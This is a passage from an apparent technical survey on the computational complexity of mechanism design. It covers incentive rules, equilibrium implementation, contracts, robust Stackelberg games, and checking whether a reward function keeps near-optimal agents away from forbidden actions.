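A designer with a different objective may still face a hard problem. *Automated Mechanism Design* proves that finding the best deterministic rule with payments is NP-complete for some objectives, even with a single agent. The proof again gives the agent one type for each member of a network. The designer wants as many types as possible to get the outcome intended for them, but each type values its friends' outcomes at 1 more than its own. If two friends both get their intended outcomes, a payment that stops one from imitating the other makes the reverse lie more attractive.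 The types that get their intended outcomes must therefore be mutual strangers, and the objective is their share of all members. Finding even a rough approximation of the largest such group is NP-hard, so settling for a nearly optimal rule doesn't help. Maximising revenue from an agent that is free to walk away is also NP-complete.

It also matters who receives the payments. If the wife pays her 2 to the husband, no money is lost and expected welfare reaches the ideal 37.3. This works because the husband's report doesn't affect what he receives. In general, though, agents who share in the payments may misreport to increase their share. *Open problem* (Conitzer 2026) asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best deterministic rule in dominant strategies if payments must add up to zero and no agent may end up worse off than by staying out. Conitzer first posed the question for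 a 2015 research programme, and it is open even for two agents.

### Reports over time

If agents report repeatedly, the designer can use later decisions to reward or punish earlier reports. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) studies a seller who offers the same buyer one item today and another later. The buyer knows how much they value today's item but has only a probability distribution for their value of the later one.

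Linking the two sales can greatly increase revenue. In one example, today's item is worth 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼ and so on up to 1,024. The later item's value follows the same pattern up to a much higher maximum, so it averages 1,024. If the seller sets a separate price for each item, expected revenue is below 4. The seller can instead charge the buyer its full bid today and later give it the second item free with a probability of the bid divided by 1,024. Bidding 1 less saves the buyer 1 today but loses it 1 in expected value later, so every positive bid leaves it equally well off. Honest bids bring in 10 on average, but if the buyer always bid 2, the seller would earn only about 2.

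Finding the best deterministic rule for two such sales is *strongly* NP-hard, so it stays hard even if all the numbers are small. The proof again uses the strangers problem. Each type has a more profitable pair of prices, but if two types that are friends were both charged theirs, one of them would lie. The problem is easy if the values on the two days are independent, or if the number of possible values on the first day is fixed. If the rule can use lotteries, the problem is easy for any fixed number of buyers and days.

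That last condition matters because lotteries are not enough over long periods. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) considers an MDP in which the principal chooses the actions but only the agent sees the state. In the motivating example, a company sets a research group's pay and headcount from its annual progress reports. If good reports lead to higher pay, the group will always report good progress.

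In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy can be based on only the current state and time. Here, the best rule may depend on the whole history of reports and actions. A linear program finds it in polynomial time if the number of steps T is fixed, but the program's size grows like (|S||A|)^T. With ten states and four actions, there are about 100 million histories after five steps and 10¹⁶ after ten. If T can grow, guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the principal's best possible utility is NP-hard. Rules that use only the current report and time can be arbitrarily worse than those that use the history, and the best of them is just as hard to approximate.

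The problem is much easier if the agent cares only about its immediate reward. The best rule then needs to store only the previous state and action, and computing it takes time proportional to T. This could describe a research group where nobody stays for more than one report.

### When the designer can check some reports

So far, an agent of any type could imitate any other type. In practice, a designer can often check part of an agent's report. For example, a person with large debts and no job can't easily pass for a wealthy one. Such checks, which researchers call partial verification, prevent some lies but can make good rules harder to find.

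The revelation principle may fail. For example, suppose applicants are weak, medium or strong, each can look one grade better than they are, and the designer wants to accept only medium and strong applicants. If the designer accepts everyone who reports "medium" or "strong", weak applicants get in by reporting "medium". Accepting only those who report "strong" works, because medium applicants can pretend to be strong and weak ones can't. But this rule relies on medium applicants lying, and no rule under which everyone reports truthfully accepts the same applicants.

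An interface that lied on the agents' behalf would not help, because a weak applicant could report "medium" to it and it would then report "strong". The revelation principle holds exactly when the possible lies are transitive, meaning that if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this condition, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even when the rule can use lotteries, there are only two outcomes and all agents have the same preferences.

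When lies are transitive, the best rule that uses lotteries can again be found with a linear program. Finding the best deterministic rule remains NP-hard, even with just three outcomes, if preferences differ between types. But if all types rank and value the outcomes in the same way, as applicants for a loan might, finding the best deterministic truthful rule is a minimum-cut problem, like Shi and Knox's choice of what to reward. Each type has a chain of links from the worst outcome to the best, and its outcome depends on where the cut crosses the chain. Links of unlimited capacity between the chains ensure that a type never gets a worse outcome than any type it can imitate.

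Lies may also be possible but costly. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) gives the example of an insurer that wants to cover only safe drivers. Cover is worth 12 to a safe driver and 20 to a risky one. A good score on a driving test costs a safe driver nothing and a risky one 15, while a perfect score costs them 10 and 30 respectively. If a good score is enough, the risky driver gains 5 by earning one. Requiring a perfect score keeps the risky driver out, but wastes 10 of the safe driver's effort. Accepting a good score and charging a fee of 6 also keeps the risky driver out, without wasting any effort.

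The revelation principle normally makes it quick to check whether a given assignment of outcomes to types is achievable, but this can be hard when lies are costly or limited. Kephart and Conitzer classify 16 such versions of the problem. All eight with only two outcomes are NP-complete, while five of the eight in which every type gets a different outcome reduce to a network-flow problem.

Checking what agents report can sometimes replace payments in deterring lies. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) finds that such checks are usually more effective with deterministic rules than with randomised rules under which honesty is best only on average.

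### Lies that remain

All these constraints use "at least as good as", so they rule out lies that benefit the liar but not lies that leave the liar equally well off. When the wife pays 2 for the painting, a mildly attached wife neither gains nor loses by claiming a strong attachment. Charging her 3 instead would make her worse off if she lied.

Bayes-Nash equilibrium allows a different kind of lie, because it only requires that the truth be best if everyone else is truthful. Under the arbitrator's threat to burn the painting, suppose the wife always claims a strong attachment and the husband always claims a mild one. She gets the painting every time. If he claimed a strong attachment too, it would burn, and if she claimed a mild one, she would have to share it. Each would be strictly worse off by changing their report, whatever their true type, so this is also an equilibrium. Expected welfare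 falls from 32.5 to 21.6, the same as if the arbitrator ignored the reports. The linear program has no constraint that rules out this equilibrium.

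## Making every equilibrium acceptable when there are several agents

What is best for one agent can depend on what the others do, so the same incentives may support both a good pattern of behaviour and a bad one. Suppose two boats share a fishing ground, and each can keep to its quota or exceed it. Their profits are as follows, with boat 1's first:

| | Boat 2 keeps its quota | Boat 2 exceeds it |
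|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 keeps its quota | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Boat 1 exceeds it | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each boat does better by exceeding its quota, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3. The designer wants both boats to keep to their quotas, and wants each to prefer this by a margin of 1. Suppose each boat gets a bonus of 2 if both keep to their quotas. As long as the other boat keeps to its quota, a boat then earns 6 by keeping to its own and 5 by exceeding it. Keeping to the quotas is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. But exceeding them is still an equilibrium, because if both boats do so, a boat that stops on its own goes from 3 to 0.

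The designer can remove the bad equilibrium by also promising boat 1 a payment of 4 if it keeps its quota while boat 2 exceeds its own. Boat 1 then does better by keeping its quota whatever boat 2 does, and boat 2's best response is to keep its quota too. The designer still pays only 4 in total, because boat 2 keeps its quota and the extra payment is never due. If boat 1's bonus could depend only on its own behaviour, the bonus would have to be 4 whatever boat 2 did, and the total would rise to 6.

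### Weak and strong implementation

Incentives *weakly* implement a goal if at least one equilibrium meets it. They *strongly* implement it if an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium meets the goal. The bonuses of 2 alone implement the goal weakly, and with the extra promise they implement it strongly. Strong implementation is the inclusion B(x) ⊆ G from the first section, with B(x) now meaning the set of equilibria.

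A designer who settles for weak implementation assumes that the agents will pick the equilibrium the designer wants. This resembles the assumption that a single agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, but it is riskier, since the agents may not be indifferent between the equilibria. Both boats would rather earn 6 than 3, but they can still end up earning 3. The revelation principle doesn't help, because it only guarantees that truthful reporting is one of the equilibria.

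Economists call the strong version full implementation. Its best-known result is by Eric Maskin, who circulated it in 1977 and published it in 1999. In his setting, the agents know one another's preferences and the designer doesn't, but the designer can choose all the rules of the game. Suppose the designer wants outcome *a* if the agents' preferences are A, but not if they are B. When the true preferences are B, the agents might all behave as if their preferences were A. To prevent this, the designer needs an outcome *b* that some agent prefers to *a* under B but not under A. If the designer offers *b* in return for an objection, that agent gains by objecting only when the preferences really are B. Maskin called this property monotonicity and proved that no game fully implements a goal that lacks it. With three or more agents, monotonicity is also sufficient if the goal always accepts an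 outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first.

### Promises that never fall due

Monderer and Tennenholtz study an outside designer with much less power, because it can only promise payments. It sees what the agents do, and they trust it to pay. A *k-implementation* is a set of promises under which every combination of undominated strategies is acceptable and costs the designer at most k.

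In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider, worth 6 to a sole user, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half its value. The designer wants them to choose different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now better for agent 1 whether agent 2 chooses the fast one (13 against 4) or the slow one (6 against 2). The slow provider is better for agent 2 whether agent 1 chooses the fast one (4 against 3) or the slow one (12 against 6). The agents therefore choose different providers, and the designer pays nothing.

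For a single desired outcome z, Monderer and Tennenholtz derive the lowest possible price:

$$k(z)=\sum_i\max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big)$$

Here U_i is agent i's payoff and z₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' strategies in z. The price is the sum of what each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate from z. For the boats, it is 1 + 1 = 2. All other promises apply only when some other agent has deviated, which doesn't happen. The price is therefore zero exactly when z is already a Nash equilibrium, and the designer can then make every other outcome irrational without paying anything.

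If the designer pays exactly the minimum, an unwanted equilibrium can survive. Suppose the designer pays each boat 1 if both keep their quotas, and promises 4 to a boat that keeps its quota while the other exceeds its own. Exceeding the quota is now a dominated strategy for both boats. But if boat 2 keeps its quota, boat 1 earns 5 either way, so it is also a Nash equilibrium for boat 1 to exceed its quota and boat 2 to collect the 4. Paying each boat slightly more than 1 when both keep their quotas removes this equilibrium.

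The promises are free only if nobody makes mistakes. If each agent picks the wrong service provider one time in a hundred, the two promises of 10 cost the designer about 0.2 per round on average. Private information can be a more serious obstacle. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe an agent who should take one action after one signal and a different action after another. After the first signal, the designer must pay at least 7 more for the first action than for the second. After the second signal, it must pay at least 1 more for the second action than for the first. Because the designer sees only the action and not the signal, no promises meet both requirements, however large the budget.

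### Which strategies should remain

A designer may be willing to accept several strategies from each agent. The price formula then no longer applies, because the designer first has to decide which of those strategies should remain undominated.

Monderer and Tennenholtz gave a proof that this problem is NP-hard and a fast algorithm for an *exact* version, in which every desired strategy must remain undominated. In 2011, Eidenbenz and colleagues pointed out that the proof was wrong and that the algorithm could miss the cheapest solution. Deng, Tang and Zheng proved NP-hardness in 2016, but only with a positive budget and either six players or two players who can randomise. In *Game Implementation*, Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem is NP-hard for two players even with a budget of zero. They also proved that the exact version is NP-hard for two players, a question Eidenbenz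 and colleagues had left open.

Like the proof for reward design, the zero-budget proof starts from exact cover. Each player has an undesired strategy for every element, and a desired strategy for every pair of an element and a set that contains it.

- If player 2 picks any pair for element 1, player 1 gets 2 from the undesired strategy for element 1. Player 1 can also get 2 from a pair for element 1, but only by picking the same pair as player 2. To make one pair dominate the undesired strategy, the designer must therefore promise player 1 a payment for the cases in which player 2 picks a different pair for element 1. This is free only if those other pairs are dominated for player 2, so only one set can remain for each element.
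- Payoffs of 1 ensure that a set that remains for one of its elements remains for all three.
- Player 2 gains by picking the element that comes after player 1's, which stops the players from restricting themselves to a few elements.

The sets that remain then form an exact cover. The argument works for any budget below 1, so the lowest cost in these games is either 0 or at least 1. Therefore, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within any fixed factor of the minimum. As in reward design, the difficulty lies in choosing the targets. The designer must choose a desired strategy to replace each undesired one, and these choices affect one another.

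Chen and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when each player has at most two strategies and a payoff that depends on at most three other players. They suggest studying games in which each player's payoff depends on only two others, or in which the dependencies form a tree.

The problem is easier when the numbers of players and strategies are both small, because the designer can then try every way of assigning each undesired strategy to a desired strategy that should dominate it. With two players who each have two desired and three undesired strategies, there are 2⁶ = 64 assignments. If the two players instead have five desired and ten undesired strategies each, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

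Eidenbenz and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind for the exact version, but Chen and colleagues found a flaw in it. If one desired strategy dominates another from the start, the algorithm can return zero payments, which leaves the second strategy dominated when it should remain. Promising each desired strategy a large payment in a situation that will never arise fixes this, because then no other strategy is always at least as good. Each desired strategy needs its own such situation. Chen and colleagues call games with enough of these situations equitable, and prove their algorithm correct for them.

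### What a designer can get for free

Chen and colleagues also describe which sets of strategies the designer can enforce without making any payment. A set is a *promise-Nash equilibrium* if, for every strategy an agent has outside the set, the agent has one inside it that does at least as well whatever the others choose from their own sets. If each agent has only one strategy in the set, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The designer can enforce such a set by promising large payments to agents who stay inside it when someone else leaves.

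Their theorem says that a designer can implement a set at zero cost if and only if the set is a promise-Nash equilibrium. This is not quite right if some of the desired strategies may be dominated. Suppose two firms can each adopt safe standard A, safe standard B or an unsafe standard. A firm earns 4 if both adopt the same safe standard, 2 if it adopts a safe standard and the other firm doesn't match it, and 3 if it adopts the unsafe standard. The designer accepts both A and B. The set of A and B isn't a promise-Nash equilibrium, because the unsafe standard beats A when the other firm chooses B, and beats B when the other firm chooses A. But the designer can still exclude the unsafe standard for free by promising each firm a large payment for choosing A whenever the other doesn't. A then dominates both B and the unsafe standard, so both firms choose A and no payment is due.

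Apart from tiny bonuses to break ties, the correct condition is that the desired set *contains* a promise-Nash equilibrium. In the example, A alone is one. If the desired set itself had to be a promise-Nash equilibrium, as the theorem states, the zero-budget problem would be easy, because a computer can quickly check whether a given set is one. That would contradict the hardness theorem. Under the correct condition, the hard part is finding the right subset.

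### Games that go on forever

Software agents and robots often interact over long periods, and the designer may care about the whole course of events. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) study this problem, which they call *equilibrium design*, in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*. In their model, all agents move at the same time, the game never ends, and each agent maximises its average payoff per step. The designer adds non-negative bonuses for particular agents in particular states, and the total offered must stay within a budget.

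In one of their examples, two robots on a small grid carry parcels back and forth between opposite corners, each along its own diagonal. Every trip takes two moves and passes through one of two middle squares, which are the same for both robots. A move costs 1 and a delivery earns 3, so each robot averages ½ per step whichever middle square it uses. In some equilibria the robots use different squares, and in others they keep meeting in the same one. Since some equilibria are already acceptable, weak implementation needs no change to the payoffs. For strong implementation, the designer can pay the first robot an extra 1 each time it arrives through one middle square, and the second robot an extra 1 each time it arrives through the other. Each robot now averages 1 per step on its intended route, and in every equilibrium they eventually stop meeting. They may still meet a few times at the start,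 because a finite number of steps doesn't affect a long-run average.

The designer states the goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for properties such as "the robots never meet" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Gutierrez and colleagues also consider GR(1), a simpler fragment whose formulas have the form "if certain things keep happening, certain other things keep happening too". An example is "if parcels keep arriving, both robots keep returning to the depot".

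An algorithm for the weak version has to recognise which paths can be equilibria. An agent will stay on a path if the others can punish any deviation by holding its average payoff to a limit no higher than what it gets on the path. Given the bonuses and the punishment strategies, a computer can work out each agent's limit and delete all moves that would let someone gain by deviating. It then looks for a path through the remaining moves that meets the goal and gives each agent at least its limit. For GR(1) goals, it can do this by linear programming, with variables for how often a repeating cycle uses each move. The bonuses, punishments and limits are a short proof that the answer is "yes", so the weak problem is in NP. Gutierrez and colleagues show that it is NP-complete.

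The strong version adds a condition:

$$\exists\ \text{bonuses}:\quad \big(\exists\ \text{an equilibrium}\big)\ \text{ and }\ \big(\forall\ \text{equilibria, the goal holds}\big)$$

Giving the bonuses and one equilibrium that meets the goal is no longer enough to show that the answer is "yes", because another equilibrium might violate the goal. The problem therefore has the form "there is an x such that for all y", and Gutierrez and colleagues prove that it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In their proof, the designer's bonuses set the x variables of a logical formula, and one of the players chooses the y variables.

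For full LTL, by contrast, weak and strong implementation are both PSPACE-complete. Checking whether some path through a known environment satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete even with no choice of bonuses and no conflict between agents. An algorithm with polynomial memory can also search for bad equilibria, so requiring every equilibrium to satisfy the goal doesn't move the problem into a higher class. Weak and strong implementation therefore differ in complexity only when the goal is easier to check.

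Finding the lowest sufficient budget is only a little harder than solving the weak or the strong problem for a given budget. The designer can use binary search, which requires solving the problem for about 20 different budgets if the budget is a whole number up to a million.

### Taxes on agents with fixed goals

Bonuses work well on agents that care only about their total payoff. In 2013, Wooldridge and colleagues studied agents that put a goal ahead of cost. In their *Boolean games*, each agent controls some true-or-false variables and wants a particular logical formula to be true. It compares costs only between outcomes that are equally good for that goal. The designer can tax actions, but no tax will make an agent give up its goal.

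*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) extends this model to games that never end, with LTL formulas as the agents' goals. For weak implementation, the designer does best by using taxes to make all costs equal. Agents then have no reason to deviate except to achieve a goal, and any other tax scheme can only remove equilibria.

Strong implementation requires the designer to remove every bad equilibrium, which may be impossible even with unlimited taxes. Suppose two robots must always use the same radio channel to achieve their goals, and the designer wants them on channel A. If both are on channel B, a robot that switches alone misses its goal, so it will stay on B however much the designer taxes it. The boats had no such overriding goals, so a large enough promise was sure to sway them.

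Hyland and colleagues characterise which finite sets of bad equilibria taxes can remove. In each equilibrium, some agent must be able to deviate without sacrificing a goal it is already achieving. The deviations must also not require any single agent to have circular preferences, such as preferring outcome B to A, C to B and A to C. A cycle of deviations is allowed if it involves at least two agents.

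Weak implementation doesn't require taxes that depend on what has happened so far, but in some games only these history-dependent taxes remove all the bad equilibria.

Deciding whether weak implementation is possible is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Deciding whether agents with LTL goals have any equilibrium at all is equally hard, so the taxes are not the source of the difficulty. Strong implementation is at least as hard to decide, and no known algorithm matches this lower bound. One reason is that some equilibria may require strategies with infinite memory.

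### Contracts for teams

A principal who can pay only for results has fewer ways to remove a bad equilibrium. Suppose a project earns 12 if two agents both work, 4 if only one does and nothing otherwise. Working costs each agent 2. Giving each agent a quarter of the reward supports joint effort, because when one agent works, the other's effort adds 8 to the reward and so 2 to its own pay. The principal keeps 6. But it is also an equilibrium for neither agent to work, because one agent working alone would add only 4, and a quarter of that doesn't cover the cost. To remove this idle equilibrium, the principal must give one agent slightly more than half and the other a quarter, which cuts the profit to just under 3. If the project earned nothing with only one agent working, no shares could remove the idle equilibrium.

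The prospects are better if the reward is submodular, meaning that each task adds less when the agents are already doing more. *Combinatorial Contract Design* describes a polynomial-time algorithm for teams in which each agent can choose any combination of its own tasks. In every pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) of the resulting contract, the principal earns at least a constant fraction of the highest profit any contract could bring.

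The main idea is to raise the agents' shares. Suppose a contract gives every agent a positive share and has a good equilibrium in which the team does the tasks S\*. Let S be any equilibrium of the new contract in which every share is doubled.

1. In the good equilibrium, each agent's part of S\* added enough to the reward for the agent's original share to cover its cost.
2. In S, no agent wants to take on its part of S\* as well, even with a doubled share. That part would therefore add at most half as much to S as it added in the good equilibrium.
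3. Because the reward is submodular, adding all of S\* to S would raise the reward by at most half the value of S\*.
4. S and S\* together are worth at least as much as S\* alone, so S must be worth at least half as much as S\*.

If the original shares add up to 30%, the principal keeps 70% of the reward in the good equilibrium. After doubling, it keeps 40% of a reward at least half as large, so its profit is at least 2/7 of what it was. If the original shares add up to more than half, doubling them would promise the agents more than the whole reward, so the algorithm has to concentrate on some of the agents instead. The guarantee covers only profit, so an equilibrium can meet it and still include a task that the principal would have liked to rule out.

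Agents that learn by trial and error may never settle on a pure equilibrium. Their average behaviour tends towards a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over joint actions under which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a fixed choice. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to all such equilibria. For submodular rewards, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a contract under which even the worst coarse correlated equilibrium yields a constant fraction of what the best one yields under any contract. The algorithm must be able to look up the reward for any set of tasks and, given any prices for the tasks, the most profitable set.

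Part of their proof shows that the principal loses at most a constant factor by planning for a pure equilibrium instead of a random one. The same is true for XOS rewards, a wider class in which the reward is the largest of several totals, each computed from its own fixed values for the tasks. It is not true for subadditive rewards, a still wider class that requires only that two sets of tasks are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Ezra and colleagues showed in 2026 that the worst-case loss for subadditive rewards is proportional to √n, where n is the number of agents.

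Guarantees for *every* equilibrium hold for a narrower class of reward functions than guarantees for a single good one. With XOS rewards, some contract always has a good pure equilibrium, but for some projects every contract also has a pure equilibrium that is worse than the best one by more than any constant factor.

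## Nearly optimal agents and the checking of a proposed reward

An agent that learns by trial and error usually ends up with a policy slightly worse than the best one, and it often keeps some randomness in its choices. No reward function can entirely prevent such an agent from taking forbidden actions. If the agent follows an optimal policy but takes a forbidden action with probability q in some state it visits, the policy's value changes continuously with q, so the loss stays below any margin ε > 0 when q is small enough. A larger penalty lowers the largest q that keeps the loss below ε, but never to zero.

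For the delivery robot in the first section, the smallest sufficient change set the reward for the garden to 8 and the reward for the road to 9, with a margin of 1. A robot that must always take the same route then takes the road. But a robot that can randomise can take the garden on 99 trips out of 100, because it earns 8.01 on average, which is less than 1 below the best possible reward of 9.

### How much misbehaviour a margin allows

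The designer can still limit how often the agent misbehaves. Let V\*(s) be the total discounted reward that an optimal agent expects from state s, and let Q\*(s,a) be what it expects if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose every forbidden action loses at least D, meaning V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) ≥ D. Then any policy whose value is less than ε below the best spends less than a fraction ε/D of its discounted time on forbidden actions.

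The proof uses a standard identity. Write μ(s,a) for the share of discounted time in which policy π takes action a in state s, and ρ\* for the best possible value. Then

$$\rho^*-\rho^{\pi}=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\big(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\big)$$

If the agent follows π for some number of steps and an optimal controller then takes over, each extra step under π adds a loss of V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), and these losses sum to the total loss. None of them is negative, because V\* is the best the agent can do. The total is therefore at least the loss from forbidden actions, which is at least D times the share of the time the agent takes them. Since the total is less than ε, that share is less than ε/D.

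For the robot, ε and D are both 1, so the limit is 100% and gives no protection. To keep the garden below 1% of trips, the designer needs a gap of 100. The smallest change that does this sets the reward for the garden to −41.5 and for the road to 58.5, and has a size of 72.8 instead of 2.83. A limit of 0.1% would require a change of size about 709.

Larger rewards help only if ε stays the same. The designer can make D as large as they like by giving permitted actions a reward of 0 and forbidden ones a reward of −D, as long as every state has a permitted action. But if the agent stops learning once it is within 1% of the range of rewards, ε is D/100 and the limit stays at 1%, however large D is.

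The limit also applies to *discounted* time, which gives little weight to the distant future. Suppose each trip is one step, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and D = 100. A robot that takes the road for 44 trips and the garden on every later trip loses 0.97, which is less than ε, so it is near-optimal. A robot with a 9% chance of entering the garden on its first trip, and no chance afterwards, is also near-optimal. If a single visit does lasting damage, a 1% limit on discounted time may be far too weak.

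Deterministic policies can be kept from forbidden actions entirely because they can't take them arbitrarily rarely. If such a policy takes one at all, it does so with at least the lowest positive visit frequency, μ_min, so D = ε/μ_min is enough. Unlike unhackability, these guarantees don't require the reward to rank all policies correctly, but they don't protect against agents that stop more than ε short of the optimum.

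### When a follower may choose any nearly best response

Game theorists study the same problem in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. Suppose a warden checks the garden gate on a share x of days, and a courier who knows x chooses between the road and the garden. The road is worth 0.5 to the courier. The garden is worth 1 on an unchecked day and 0 on a checked one, so it is worth 1 − x on average. The warden gets 1 − 0.4x if the courier takes the road and 0 otherwise.

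The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Computing it requires solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. In the example, the warden checks on half the days, which makes the road and the garden equally good for the courier. The warden gets 0.8 if the courier takes the road, as the solution assumes, but nothing if the courier takes the garden.

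Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any action whose utility is less than δ below the best, and assume that it picks the one that is worst for the leader. With all utilities between 0 and 1, the leader solves

$$\max_x\ \min_{j\in B_\delta(x)} u_L(x,j),\qquad B_\delta(x)=\Big\{j:\ u_F(x,j)>\max_{k}u_F(x,k)-\delta\Big\}$$

where u_L and u_F are the leader's and the follower's utilities. This is the opposite of the assumption behind approximately incentive-compatible contracts, where the agent takes the principal's preferred action whenever it is nearly best. With δ = 0.1, the warden has to check on 60% of days and gets 0.76.

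Gan and colleagues prove that a small δ usually reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. Let Δ be the largest margin by which the leader can make any follower action it chooses beat all the others. If δ is below Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ. The proof mixes the ordinary solution with the strategy that most strongly favours the intended response, which gets a weight of δ/Δ. In the example, Δ is 0.5, so the warden gives 80% weight to "check on half the days" and 20% to "check every day", and therefore checks on 60% of days. The guaranteed payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, well below the actual 0.76.

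When Δ is small, finding a good strategy can be hard. Gan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to come within 1/(2n) of the leader's best payoff, where n is the number of follower actions. They reduce from exact cover, as in the proof for reward design. The leader has one action for each set, and the follower has one action for each element, one for each set and one neutral action.

- The action for an element gives the leader 0. It is near-best unless the leader plays the sets containing that element with a total probability of about 1/k, where k is the number of sets in an exact cover.
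- The action for a set becomes near-best as soon as the leader plays that set with more than a tiny probability, and it gives the leader only that probability.

To get 1/k, the leader must therefore play each set either almost never or with a probability of at least 1/k. Take the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}, with k = 2. The leader gets ½ by playing each of the first two sets half the time. If {3,5,6} replaces {4,5,6}, there is no exact cover, and all three sets would need a probability of about one half. Those probabilities would sum to more than 1, so the action for some element stays near-best and the leader gets 0.

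Contracts with a short list of outcomes avoid this difficulty because the payments link the two sides' payoffs. A general Stackelberg game may not have this link.

The hardness result rules out a scheme whose running time is polynomial in both the input and the required precision. It leaves room for slower ones, and Gan and colleagues found one whose running time is proportional to

$$m^{\lceil \log(2n)/(2\eta^2)\rceil}\; n\log n$$

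for m leader actions and an error of η. The exponent grows with log n, so the time is *quasi-polynomial*, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. The scheme goes through a grid of coarse strategies, one of which gives nearly the same leader payoffs as the best strategy. However, two strategies with similar payoffs can leave the follower with different near-best responses. Around each grid point, the scheme therefore uses linear programs to look for a nearby strategy under which an acceptable response beats all the bad ones by δ.

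With ten leader actions, 30 follower actions and an error of 0.1, the grid has about 2 × 10¹⁵ points. There are only about a billion possible sets of near-best responses, so trying every set is faster here, although it is slower in theory.

Gan and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every fixed error. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves that achieving a small fixed error is NP-hard in a related model with risk-averse players. In the games used in the proof, the follower's exact response is easy to compute, so the difficulty lies in the leader's choice. Because the model is different, the result doesn't settle Gan and colleagues' question.

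### Why leaders need a margin

The warden's problem at x = 0.5 is typical. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in almost all games the leader has a unique best commitment. Either that commitment involves no randomness and the follower has a single best response to it, or it is random and the follower is indifferent between the response the leader wants and one that is worse for the leader. If the leader's payoffs are random numbers between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is random and the worse response harms the leader by at most h is at most a constant times h/W.

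A tiny adjustment protects the leader against ties, but not against small mistakes. If the warden checks on 51% of days, the road is strictly better for the courier and the warden gets 0.796. But the garden is then only 0.01 worse for the courier, who may overlook such a small difference and still take it.

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studies a leader with several followers who may settle on any approximate equilibrium, in which none of them could gain more than ε by deviating. As ε shrinks to zero, the leader's guaranteed payoff may approach a limit strictly below its payoff in the worst exact equilibrium. A leader who plans only for exact equilibria can therefore be too optimistic, however small the followers' mistakes are. The paper characterises the limit in continuous time only under strong assumptions that its original problem violates, and leaves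 a full solution to later work.

Similar problems arise when the leader influences the follower with information. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which one apple in three is good. A buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one. The seller commits to labelling all good apples and 49.9% of bad ones "probably good", and sells about two thirds of all the apples. But a buyer who believes that only 32% of apples are good never buys. If the seller labels only 40% of the bad apples "probably good", this buyer still buys, and the seller sells 60% of all the apples.

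*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) proves that, under natural assumptions, nearly optimal receivers hardly change what a sender can achieve. Yang and Zhang show that such receivers do change the computation, because recommending an action is no longer always optimal and can halve the sender's payoff. No polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact optimum unless P equals NP, but the problem is easy when there are few actions or few states of the world, and a quasi-polynomial-time approximation scheme exists for the general case.

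### Checking a reward that someone has proposed

A designer may already have a reward function and want only to check it. No reward function can completely rule out forbidden actions by near-optimal agents that can randomise, so the useful question is how much time such an agent could spend on them. A linear program finds the exact answer. It maximises the total share of forbidden actions over the shares μ(s,a), which must be consistent with the environment's transitions and give a value of at least ρ\* − ε. The maximum is at most ε/D.

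It is hard for a designer to decide whether any near-optimal deterministic policy takes a forbidden action. This follows in a few steps from a theorem about networks. *The Directed Homeomorphism Problem*, by Fortune, Hopcroft and Wyllie, determined which patterns of paths are hard to find in a network of one-way links. One hard case is finding a path from a start S to a goal T that passes through a given point I and never visits any point twice.

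Any such network can be translated into a reward-checking problem:

1. Each of the n points becomes a state, and each link becomes an action that leads along it with certainty. A dead end gets an action that stays put.
2. Once the agent reaches T, it stays there and earns 1 at every step. Everything else earns 0.
3. All actions at I are forbidden.
4. The discount factor is 1 − 1/n², and ε is 0.1.

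A deterministic policy that returns to a point repeats the same loop forever, so a policy that reaches T visits each point at most once. It therefore takes at most n − 1 steps and loses less than 1/n compared with arriving immediately. With 100 points, for example, every policy that reaches T has a value above 0.99, and every other policy has a value of 0. The near-optimal policies are therefore exactly those that reach T, and one of them passes through I exactly when the network contains the required path.

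A single bad policy is enough to prove that a reward fails, so deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. This proof does not seem to have been published, but *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result, that it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic policy can meet two thresholds at once, such as a minimum reward and a minimum probability of reaching a given state.

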